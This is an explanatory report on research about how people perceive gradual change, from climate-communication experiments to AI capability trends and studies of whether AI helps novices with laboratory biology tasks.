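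In *Tipping points ahead?*, Formanski, Pein and colleagues (2022) came fairly close to testing this question by comparing messages about steady and accelerating warming. In the summer of 2020 they randomly assigned 381 people, nearly all German and most in their twenties, to four groups. One group read that temperatures would rise steadily if emissions did not fall, and watched a straight line appear on a graph. Another read that the climate would change abruptly once warming passed certain thresholds, known as tipping points, and watched a curve that became steeper. A third group read only general facts about climate change, and the fourth read nothing.

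People who saw the steepening curve thought abrupt changes in the climate were more likely than those who saw the straight line did, with average ratings of 5.57 and 4.81 on a seven-point scale. But all four groups perceived practically the same risk, with averages between 5.62 and 5.67 on a seven-point scale. According to a Bayesian analysis, the risk ratings were about 81 times more likely if the messages made no difference than if they did.

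The participants were already worried about climate change, so their concern had little room to increase. The graphs were also abstract and did not indicate when warming might pass a tipping point. The experiment therefore shows only that the shape of a curve had no effect on a concerned audience. A concrete figure for the speed of warming might still have an effect.

Participants could also pledge to give an environmental organisation part of a €50 voucher if they won it in a lottery. Those who saw either graph pledged about €7 more on average than those who read nothing, whether the line was straight or curved. The graphs may not have caused the increase, because neither graph group pledged significantly more than the people who read only general facts.

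Reporting the date of a change may not increase concern either. In 2015 Ballard and Lewandowsky found a benefit in telling people that a climate change was certain but its timing was not, instead of giving a fixed date and an uncertain amount. *Does ‘When’ really feel more certain than ‘If’?* reports two failures to replicate that result. This doesn't contradict the Swiss finding that questions about time led to better estimates of an outbreak, because the Swiss students were calculating a number, not judging how serious a threat was.

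### Lake ice and winter temperatures

There is better evidence that the kind of data people see affects how they respond. The idea for the main experiment came from Princeton, New Jersey, where residents used to skate on Lake Carnegie. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' own account, describes how Grace Liu, then an undergraduate, searched newspaper archives and talked to long-term residents. She found that skating had declined sharply over a century and that residents missed it. The town had escaped dramatic floods and wildfires, so the decline in skating was one of the clearest local signs of warming.

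Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, tested whether a record of lake freezing affects people more than a temperature record does. They told American participants about an invented town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on the local lake. One randomly chosen group then saw a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The other group saw a *binary display*, a chart that shows only whether something happened in each period, in this case whether the lake froze each winter. The researchers generated both sets of data to be equally strongly correlated with time.

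Participants rated the impact of climate change on the town from 1 to 10. The binary lake display raised ratings by 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54) compared with the temperature graph. SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump* gives the averages as 7.5 for the lake display and 6.6 for the temperature graph. At this effect size, a random member of the lake group would give a higher rating than a random member of the temperature group about 61% of the time. The paper's abstract gives 799 participants, while SciComm Bites gives 766 for this experiment, perhaps because the researchers excluded some people.

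People who saw the lake display also thought the town's temperature had risen more, although only the other group had seen temperatures. Liu and her co-authors then repeated the experiment with real records from five Northern Hemisphere lakes at risk of losing their ice. Among 235 participants, the average rating was 7.8 with the lake display and 6.7 with the temperature graph, so the effect did not depend on invented data.

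The experiment shows that people respond more to some records of a trend than to others. It doesn't show that a trend works better than a level, because both groups saw 80 years of change. Testing that would require a third group that learned only about the latest winter.

The two graphs differed in subject as well as format. People can picture and regret the end of skating, but with a temperature curve they have to work out the consequences of warming themselves. It may be reasonable to give a higher rating for "impact" after seeing a specific consequence. The researchers acknowledge that emotional connection and reduced mental effort could both have played a part. Testing a yes-or-no chart of whether each winter was above a certain temperature would help separate the effect of format from the effect of subject.

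### Why people see a sudden break

Liu and colleagues think that yes-or-no data create an illusion of sudden change. Their computational modelling supported this explanation, and so did an experiment with about 400 people. Each participant saw one of the two graphs for the invented town. The researchers asked participants whether they noticed a *changepoint*, a point where the pattern clearly shifts, and which year had the biggest shift. Among those who saw the lake graph, 73% noticed a changepoint, compared with 56% of those who saw the temperature graph. The lake group also agreed more closely on the year.

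A simple model shows how gradual warming can produce this impression. Suppose the lake freezes whenever the average temperature of the winter is below a threshold c. If winters vary around a long-run average μ with a standard deviation σ, and follow the usual bell curve, the chance of a freeze is

P(freeze) = Φ((c − μ)/σ)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the value in brackets. The table uses a threshold of −1 °C, a standard deviation of 1.5 °C and a long-run average that rises by 3 °C in 80 years.

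| Year | Long-run average winter temperature | Chance that the lake freezes |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | −3.00 °C | 91% |
| 1959 | −2.25 °C | 80% |
| 1979 | −1.50 °C | 63% |
| 1999 | −0.75 °C | 43% |
| 2019 | 0.00 °C | 25% |

The probability of freezing falls gradually in this model. The lake would freeze in about 32 of the first 40 winters and 17 of the last 40, with frozen and unfrozen years mixed throughout. But chance will produce a few runs of unfrozen winters, and a reader may mistake the start of one for the moment the climate changed. Eighty yes-or-no results are also too few to distinguish a steady decline from a single drop with much confidence.

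It is less certain that seeing a break makes people more concerned. In both groups, those who noticed a break rated the impact of climate change higher, but the researchers could not randomly assign people to notice one, and people who already thought the impact was large may have been more inclined to see a break. The German participants who saw a steepening curve also came to expect abrupt changes without perceiving more risk, although they were thinking about the future of the whole planet rather than the history of one town.

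### Does the binary display mislead?

One can object that the lake display works by suggesting an abrupt shift that never took place. Rachit Dubey, who co-wrote the paper, told the environmental magazine Grist, "We are not hoodwinking people", arguing that both graphs represent the same amount of warming. The researchers also stress in the paper that they compared datasets with equivalent trends and did not select only part of the data.

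The data are accurate, but people can still draw a false conclusion from them. Nearly three quarters of the lake group saw a break in a gradual process, which the researchers call an illusion. The researchers also can't say whether the higher ratings were more accurate. Dubey's case is strongest if people normally underestimate gradual change, because the illusion might then bring them closer to the truth. It would still mislead them about how the change happened, and they might expect the next one to be sudden too.

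How much change a binary display shows also depends on how close the temperature is to the threshold. If the town in the model were 6 °C colder, the same 3 °C of warming would leave the lake freezing in more than 99% of winters, and the display would show almost no change. A communicator could therefore make the same warming look striking by choosing lakes that have recently stopped freezing, or trivial by choosing lakes far from the threshold. Pass-or-fail milestones for AI models have the same weakness, because the results change only when a model's ability is close to the pass mark.

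A communicator could keep the lake display and add a caption saying that freezing gradually became less common, or show the number of frozen winters in each decade. In the model, there would be about nine frozen winters in a decade around 1939, six around 1979 and two or three around 2019. Either change would make the gradual decline easier to see, but it might weaken the display's effect if that effect depends on the illusion.

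### Warming stripes and missing labels

A chart can also show change without stating its size. In 2018 the climate scientist Ed Hawkins published his "warming stripes", a row of vertical bars, one for each year since 1850, with darker blue for colder years and darker red for warmer ones. Unlike the lake display, the stripes show gradations, but the best-known version has no dates or temperatures.

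Dawson, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Know Your Stripes?*, tested warming stripes on 315 adults in Britain. About a third saw the blue and red stripes, a third saw the same pattern in yellow and purple, and a control group saw no graph. Participants estimated the warming at 6.8 °C on average, when the actual figure was about 1.1 °C. Only 17% gave an answer between 0 °C and 2 °C, and the stripes did not significantly change that share. They also did not affect how much risk people perceived or how much public money they wanted to spend on the environment.

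The average answer was about six times too high, even though people may not notice warming in their own lives. It is therefore risky to assume that every audience underestimates slow change and needs a more dramatic chart. Someone who thinks the planet has already warmed by nearly 7 °C might also be reassured by a forecast of another degree.

Dawson and colleagues reported that people who saw stripes for the first time made even higher estimates than people who had never seen them (7.5 °C versus 5.9 °C). That comparison is doubtful because the two groups of newcomers were probably not alike. Random assignment should have produced similar shares of newcomers, but 85% of the control group said they had not seen such a graph before the study, compared with 58% of those who had just looked at one.

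The evidence that stripes made people less willing to cut their own emissions is also weak. On an 11-point scale, average willingness was 5.7 among people who saw stripes and 6.2 in the control group. The reported P value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in one direction, and a two-sided test gives about 0.057. A regression showed a clearer difference, but it adjusted for worry and other answers that the graph could have affected.

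In a second study with another 315 people, Dawson and his co-authors added dates and temperatures to the stripes. People who saw this version estimated past and future warming more accurately than those who saw unlabelled stripes, and found the graph more likeable and helpful. The bars in this version also varied in height, so the labels may not explain all of the difference.

### Saying that a behaviour is becoming more common

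Psychologists have compared change and level more directly in research on social norms. A *static norm* is a message about how common a behaviour is now, and a *dynamic norm* is a message that it is becoming more common. In 2017 Gregg Sparkman and Gregory Walton told some people that 30% of Americans make an effort to eat less meat, and others that 30% had started to make this effort in recent years. The second message made people more interested in eating less meat themselves. In a café, a dynamic-norm message roughly doubled the share of customers who ordered a meatless lunch, compared with a static one.

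Later attempts to replicate the findings on meat eating failed, so the café result does not reliably show how much difference such a message makes. Even a reliable result might not apply to reports of a growing danger. People who hear that others are changing their diet may want to join them, or may expect to be in the majority soon, but a rising temperature gives them no example to follow.

### Linking extreme weather to climate change

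Scientists can also describe change by estimating how much more likely climate change has made heat waves or floods. In *Communicating the Impact of Climate Change on Extreme Weather*, Thomas-Walters, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) tested such messages on 10,813 people in India, the United Kingdom and the United States between April and June 2024. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

Participants in the four message groups read a paragraph about the dangers of extreme weather. Its last sentence said that, according to scientists, climate change had made heat waves or floods in 2023 "at least 200% more likely" or "at least 3 times more likely", depending on the group. One control group read the same paragraph without the last sentence, and another read about cheetahs.

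Before reading anything, 65% of participants believed that climate change had made extreme weather in 2023 "a lot" or "extremely" more likely. Compared with the text about cheetahs, the messages raised this share by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Neither the numerical format nor the type of event mentioned, heat waves or floods, made a significant difference. In an earlier American study of a single heat wave, the same research group found percentages slightly more effective.

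Part of the increase came from just reading about extreme weather. The paragraph without the last sentence raised belief by 0.06 standard deviations on the five-point scale, while the most effective messages raised it by 0.14. Messages about floods also strengthened beliefs about heat waves, and vice versa. People seem to have absorbed the general link to climate change more than the specific figure. Every message that made the link also contained a number, so the trial can't show whether the number added anything.

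The messages had little effect on anything other than these beliefs. Three of the four raised worry about climate change, by at most 0.06 standard deviations. Only the two heat-wave messages raised support for government action, by 0.03 standard deviations, and British participants accounted for most of that increase. Only 3.2% of participants clicked on a link for more information, and none of the messages made people significantly more likely to do so.

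All four messages worked in Britain and the United States, but only one had a significant effect in India, where 82% already held the belief. In all three countries, participants answered soon after reading what scientists had concluded, so the trial doesn't show whether the change in belief would last.

Telling people that a flood is now "3 times more likely" also leaves out how likely it is. Tripling raises a 1% annual chance to 3%, and a 20% chance to 60%. People preparing for a flood would need the new probability as well as the increase. The researchers used the phrase to mean three times as likely, but some readers may think the chance rose by three times its original value, which would make the flood four times as likely.

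### Revised forecasts and the trend effect

People can also see a trend where there is little reason to expect one. In the *trend effect*, people expect a forecast that has been revised upward or downward to be revised again in the same direction. Hohle and Teigen (2015), in *Forecasting forecasts*, first demonstrated this with 62 students in Oslo. The students read about a climate scientist's forecasts from 2000 and 2013, then predicted what she would say ten years later. Some students read that her forecast had risen and others that it had fallen, but the 2013 figure was the same for both groups.

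In a second study, 243 Americans read similar forecasts of the chance that the world would warm by about 3 °C by 2100. Half read that a scientist had made the forecasts, and half that a computer model had. The table shows what people in both studies expected next.

| Forecast for 2100 | First forecast | Latest forecast | Average prediction of next forecast | Share who expected a further move in the same direction |
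|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-level rise (students) | 20 cm | 40 cm | 50.1 cm | 64% |
| Sea-level rise (students) | 60 cm | 40 cm | 36.9 cm | 53% |
| Chance of 3 °C warming (students) | 60% | 70% | 75.4% | 78% |
| Chance of 3 °C warming (students) | 80% | 70% | 62.2% | 66% |
| The same, from a scientist (Americans) | 60% | 70% | 76.7% | 83% |
| The same, from a scientist (Americans) | 80% | 70% | 63.8% | 65% |
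| The same, from a computer (Americans) | 60% | 70% | 69.2% | 63% |
| The same, from a computer (Americans) | 80% | 70% | 59.5% | 74% |

Most people expected the rising computer forecast to rise further, but some participants gave very low figures, which brought the average slightly below 70%. Few people in any group expected the latest forecast to stay the same.

For a forecaster who uses all the available evidence, the latest forecast should be the best guess of the next one. If p₁ is today's probability and p₂ is the probability after new evidence arrives, then

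E(p₂ | what the forecaster knows now) = p₁

where E stands for the average expected value. Suppose new evidence will move the forecast to either 80% or 60%. If the two are equally likely, the average is 70%, and 70% is the right forecast today. If the forecaster thought there was a three-in-four chance of ending up at 80%, the average would be 75%, and she should already be saying 75%.

Real forecasters may revise their estimates too cautiously, and if they do, it makes sense to expect another revision in the same direction. Hohle and Teigen included the computer model to test whether this explained the results, and most people still expected the trend to continue. They suggest that people confuse a change in a forecast with a change in the thing being forecast. If the sea has risen because ice is melting, it will probably keep rising as long as the ice keeps melting. But when a scientist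 raises her estimate from 20 cm to 40 cm, she has learned something new, and the sea has not risen by 20 cm in the meantime.

Participants in the experiments knew almost nothing about why the forecasts had changed, and may have assumed that the researchers mentioned the first one for a reason. When asked for a number, they had little to base it on except a pattern in the two forecasts.

The trend also affected people's expectations more than their own worry. In another study, 78 students compared mountains with a "moderate" risk of landslides. About two thirds thought people living below a mountain would worry more if its risk had risen from low than if it had fallen from high. But the students were equally divided over which mountain's landslide would surprise them more.

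A study asked 210 Americans about earthquake risk in either one of three cities or all three side by side. The risk had risen from 20% to 35% in the first city, stayed at 40% in the second and fallen from 60% to 45% in the third. People expected the next estimate to be about 40% in each city, but those who saw all three were less worried about the first, where the current risk was lowest. Among those who saw only one, worry did not differ significantly between cities. A clear comparison of current levels can evidently keep a rising trend from dominating people's judgement of a risk.

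The University of Toronto's *What's the likelihood of THAT happening?* describes research by Sam Maglio in which a 30% chance felt more likely after an upward revision than after a downward one. A weather forecaster who adds "up from 20%" or "down from 40%" to a 30% forecast may therefore change how people understand it.

In *When probabilities change*, Hohle and Teigen (2018) looked for conditions that would remove the trend effect. The effect persisted when people first considered reasons for the revision, and even when two different experts made the two forecasts. It disappeared when people saw an earlier forecast that broke the pattern, such as a 70% forecast before a rise from 60% to 70%. Publishing the whole series of forecasts may therefore keep people from reading too much into the latest revision, provided the earlier forecasts went both up and down.

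### Do revisions damage trust?

Forecasters sometimes avoid revising a forecast because they fear losing people's trust. In October 2016, forecasters warned of destructive winds in western Washington State three days ahead. The danger was receding by late Friday, but they did not immediately downgrade Saturday's forecast. The extreme winds never came, and critics across the country accused them of gross exaggeration.

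Burgeno and Joslyn (2020), in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, describe this case and test whether changing a forecast reduces trust more than getting it wrong. In their first experiment, 363 students advised schools on whether to close because of snow. They saw one forecast two days ahead and a second the day before, made their decision and then learned how much snow had fallen. They lost points for closing a school and lost more for keeping it open in heavy snow. After each decision, they rated their trust in the forecasts on a six-point scale.

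Average trust was 3.21 when the two forecasts agreed and 3.07 when they differed, an effect of 0.24 standard deviations. Accuracy had a larger effect of 0.79 standard deviations, with average trust at 3.35 when the second forecast was right and 2.93 when it was wrong. When the second forecast was wrong, trust did not differ significantly between forecasts that had changed and those that had not.

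The comparison was slightly uneven because the wrong forecasts were always two inches off and on the wrong side of the threshold for closing schools, whereas the revisions averaged an inch and a half. Two further experiments varied the size of the revisions, and inaccuracy still reduced trust more than the revisions did in most cases. Burgeno and Joslyn advise forecasters not to sacrifice accuracy for consistency.

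People's judgments of a forecast also depend on how it was revised. *Trusting an uncertain forecaster* (Løhre, Teigen and Hohle, 2015) studied climate forecasts that give a range, such as warming of 1.4 °C to 3.1 °C by 2100. People trusted an expert who had narrowed the range more than one who had widened it, although an expert may have good reason to become less certain. In the 2018 studies, when the event happened, people judged a forecast that had fallen from 50% to 40%, and so had moved in the wrong direction, as less accurate than a single forecast of 40%.

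## What do AI capability trends and uplift studies show so far?

AI models have improved quickly on tests of software, mathematics and biology since early 2025. Yet the largest public trial of AI help in a laboratory found no significant benefit for novices. Researchers repeat the capability tests with each new generation of models, so the results show a trend, but the trial measured uplift only once, with models from the summer of 2025.

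### How fast have time horizons grown?

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) calls this about a working week, although 27 hours is closer to three and a half eight-hour days.

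A doubling time of 3.6 months means growth of about 21% a month, or tenfold in a year. The rise from 1 hour to 27 hours over 20 months was slightly slower, at about 4.8 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. If the time horizon had doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 47 hours. The three numbers therefore don't fit a single exponential curve, though the gap may mean little, since METR changed its tasks during the period and the 1-hour figure is rounded.

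To measure a time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. A model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)ᵇ]

where p is the probability of success, t is the time a human expert needs, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. For an 80% chance of success, the task has to be shorter, at h × 0.25^(1/b). If b were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of just under 7 hours.

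The hours measure how difficult a task is for a person, not how long a model can work alone. When models succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. A model with a 50% success rate doesn't have an even chance on every task. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

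### Is the trend an artefact of the measurement?

METR treats the average human time for each task as exact, even if few people attempted the task or nobody completed it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) included this uncertainty in the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported time horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

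The trend is more reliable than the level because an error that multiplies every time horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. Undercounting COVID-19 infections likewise left their doubling time unchanged. An error by a factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so at the current pace it would shift when models reached a given horizon by only about four months.

The trend would be wrong if the error depended on task length. For example, METR may have found more capable people for its harder tasks, though ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data. Those people would have finished the harder tasks faster than the people who did the easier tasks would have. The time horizons of the newest models would then be too low, and the true growth would be faster than reported.

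Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

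Fithian's finding mainly affects the early part of the trend, when models passed through a range of task lengths in which longer tasks were hardly more difficult. Outside that range, difficulty rose almost in proportion to the logarithm of task length, as METR's method assumes. The finding can't explain the growth since March 2025, which started from a time horizon of about an hour.

The latest horizons are also harder to measure than the earlier ones. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. The newer set has longer tasks, but according to Faisal most of its human completion times are estimates. The 27-hour figure is therefore less certain than the March 2025 figure of about an hour.

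### Work without checkable answers

Most of these tests use tasks that a computer can mark, and AI may be improving faster on such tasks than on others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress clearly accelerated on several of the four capability measures it examined, around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024. These models work through a problem in steps before they answer. Developers train them partly by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

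METR has begun testing models on such tasks. Faisal reports that METR asked models to design AI evaluations for its own research, and that its staff found none of the designs good enough to use. The staff rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from a year earlier, when they rated every model "clearly below the bar". However, ratings like these on a few tasks aren't enough to calculate a doubling time.

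Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the growth in time horizons greatly exaggerates what AI can do in practice. He used data OpenAI and Google had published on how AI performs on real work inside the companies. According to Faisal, Naam's figures for the internal time horizons at an 80% success rate were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's results were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

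Those ratios make the comparison look more direct than it is. METR did not measure the longer horizons, which come from converting scores on an index of many benchmarks into time horizons. But METR also found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of using an automatic check. Both findings suggest that the level of performance is much lower on real work than on test tasks.

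It is less clear whether the trend is slower too. METR found similar exponential growth in several fields, though their time horizons differed. According to Naam, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Four months of data from one company is too little to settle the question, but if he is right, a 3.6-month doubling time would not apply to ordinary work.

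### Mathematics and biology benchmarks

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. When its Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

This rise can't have a lasting doubling time, because no score can exceed 100%. Epoch AI has declared the tier saturated, meaning that it is so easy for the best models that their scores don't show which is better. If scores stay near the maximum, they won't show whether models are still improving. Epoch AI also revised the tier between the two dates, so the scores may not be exactly comparable.

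Models outperformed human experts on several biology benchmarks in 2025. One was the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of practical questions about problems in virology research. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites an April 2025 result in which the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists on this test, even in their own specialities. According to Hong and colleagues, models also outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge and experiment planning.

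These are written tests, and experts wrote many of the questions in technical language. A novice may not know which questions to ask, may not recognise a wrong answer, and still has to do the physical work even when the answer is good. Hong and colleagues chose the models for their trial partly for their high scores on such benchmarks, so the trial tested whether that ability would help beginners in a laboratory.

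### The wet-lab trial

The research organisation Active Site ran the eight-week trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most participants were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science, but none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before the random assignment.

Participants worked alone on five tasks, with goals but no instructions for reaching them. The AI group used models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with no active safety classifiers. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the criteria. The main analysis counted people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as not having completed the tasks.

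A slightly smaller share of the AI group completed all three core tasks, which was the main outcome, but the group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The largest apparent benefit was in growing cells, one of the core tasks.

| Outcome | AI group | Control group | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Completed the cell-growing task, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
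| Completed the cell-growing task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The evidence that AI access helped with the cell-growing task is only suggestive. Hong and colleagues write that it improved performance, but the difference was not significant among all participants, only among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions, and AI access could have affected who kept attending. The researchers also used one-sided tests and did not correct for testing several tasks. But the AI group did finish this task about six days earlier on average (P = 0.02) and needed fewer attempts.

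AI also seemed to help with intermediate steps. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher in the AI group. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because people who reach a late step have usually completed the earlier ones. Using a statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps, the researchers estimated the probability that AI helped people progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

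After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks to get a more precise estimate. They estimated that AI help would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. Given their statistical model and the data, there was a 95% probability that the true multiplier lay between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all.

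It would therefore be wrong to say that AI made novices 1.4 times as likely to produce a virus. The estimate applies to a typical single task, and its interval includes the possibility of no effect. The tasks used harmless materials, and participants did not combine them into one continuous project. The AI group's slightly lower completion rate also doesn't show that AI made novices perform worse.

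### Written tasks and trials with experts

Zhang and colleagues found much larger uplift when novices answered questions or did biology tasks on a computer. They gave problems from eight benchmarks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest problems. With AI, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results.

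There is reason to be cautious about the exact size of the effect. Ten of the novices alternated between working with and without AI instead of being randomly assigned to one condition. Zhang and colleagues describe a roughly fourfold increase on one benchmark as the most extreme case, so the overall figure probably overstates the gain on a typical benchmark. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI, while the novices had ample time.

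This study found much more uplift than the wet-lab trial, even though both relied largely on the same generation of models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Safeguards are unlikely to explain the gap, because the models in the wet-lab trial had no safety classifiers and 89.6% of participants in the written study reported little difficulty getting the information they needed. The most obvious remaining difference is that one study tested written work and the other tested lab work.

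AI companies have run smaller studies before releasing new models. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic found notable uplift when novices worked on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons, and that this finding contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They note that earlier uplift studies often had only 8 to 10 participants, so a few unusually able people could have changed the results.

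Trials with experts have produced inconsistent results. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on written tasks, with either GPT-4 and the internet or the internet alone. On a ten-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-4 is several generations old, so this result is a poor guide to current models.

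*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker et al., 2025) randomly allowed or prohibited AI on 246 tasks that 16 experienced programmers did in software projects they knew well. The programmers expected AI to save them time, but they took 19% longer with it. Good benchmark results therefore don't guarantee uplift, even when users are experts and do all the work on a computer.

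The table compares the four trials. Their outcomes use different measures, so the sizes of the effects are not directly comparable.

| Trial | Participants | Work | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory tasks | No significant difference in completing the core tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Written and computer tasks in biology | About four times as accurate |
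| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists, 50 students | Written tasks in biology | Small gains, not significant |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 programmers | Software tasks | 19% slower |

"Little measured effect" fairly describes AI help for novices in the wet-lab trial, but not uplift research as a whole. Other wet-lab evidence is limited, since Hong and colleagues say that earlier studies were rare and had no more than ten participants or covered only a short period.

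### Too few successes to detect an effect

Part of the contrast between benchmarks and the wet-lab trial could be due to low *statistical power*, the probability that a study will detect a real effect. Hong and colleagues planned for 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Outside forecasters also expected far more people to succeed than did.

The researchers later calculated how likely the trial was to detect a substantial benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of completion, the completion rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 12%, and the trial would have had only a 36% chance of finding a significant difference. If AI had tripled the odds, the rate would have risen to about 17%, and the chance of finding a significant difference would have been 73%.

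Low statistical power can explain the lack of a significant result, but probably not the whole difference from the written study. The combined estimate for a typical laboratory task has an upper limit of 2.62, just below the written study's lower limit of 2.63. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured different outcomes and calculated their ranges differently, but it suggests that mid-2025 models gave novices less help with laboratory work than with written problems.

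### Hands-on skill and inexperience with AI

Laboratory work depends partly on *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people gain by doing or watching something and find hard to put into words. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This may be because videos can show how to handle equipment, which is hard to convey in a model's written instructions.

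But hands-on skill seems to have mattered more in some tasks than in others. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard without a teacher, because it requires careful technique and judging the cells by eye, but more than half of the control group managed it. The trial provided the laboratory and its materials, so it did not test whether AI could help novices obtain them.

Inexperience with AI may have been another obstacle. In the written study, models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices must sometimes have ignored good answers or asked poor questions. In the wet-lab trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Participants' total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process).

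Hong and colleagues found no significant link between how much people used AI and whether they completed the cell-growing task, which suggests that more use alone wasn't enough to make AI helpful. Inexperience could still be a cause, because people who were struggling may have asked more questions, and a few good questions may help more than many poor ones.

Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, the AI group came to think that the models had helped less, while the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the AI group's disappointment probably had more to do with the models than with the difficulty of the work.

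### Wrong advice

In November 2026 the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND published a reanalysis of the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) focused on one of the core tasks, which began with planning that participants could do entirely on a computer. A capable model should have been able to help with that planning, whatever the user's manual skills.

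Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the notebooks showed that only 29 used an approach in their last attempt that could have worked, and 12 completed the task. The original analysis had suggested that nearly everyone planned correctly, because it counted 56 of the 60 as having made the right request. But many of those 56 had also requested wrong options.

| Stage | People in the AI group | Share of previous stage |
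|---|---|---|
| Joined the trial | 77 | – |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used a workable approach | 29 | 48% |
| Completed the task | 12 | 41% |

On the original count, 12 of the 56 people with the right materials succeeded, or 21%, which made a lack of hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. On the new count, 41% of those with a workable approach succeeded. If all 60 had used a workable approach and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who planned well may also have been better at laboratory work.

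Rodriguez and colleagues attribute some of the failures to the models, which often gave incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had already seen signs of this in their study, where the AI group made its first request for materials sooner than the control group but took about as long to make a correct one. The models seem to have helped people get started without making their plans more accurate.

The new counts cover only the AI group, so they can't show whether wrong advice left participants worse off than searching the internet would have. The faults in a plan also may not have come from a model, since participants could have misunderstood or ignored good advice. But the reanalysis does show that the trial's low completion rate is weak evidence for a barrier that only hands-on experience can remove.

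Rodriguez and colleagues also compared the accuracy of advice from mid-2025 and 2026 models. The newer models no longer made several of the mistakes that had mattered most in the trial, and they handled poorly written questions much better. These improvements would address two of the likely causes of failure, wrong advice and users' inexperience. However, the comparison did not include novices using the newer models in a laboratory, so it is evidence of better advice but not of greater uplift.

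## How well can AI trends be projected into future uplift?

AI models give better laboratory advice than they did in mid-2025, so a repeat of the wet-lab trial might find more uplift. Exponential growth bias would lead people forecasting the result to expect too little from AI. So far, forecasters have often underestimated benchmark scores but greatly overestimated what novices with AI would achieve in the laboratory.

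### Forecasts of the wet-lab trial

Before the trial's results were available, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to complete the three core tasks, but only 5.2% did.

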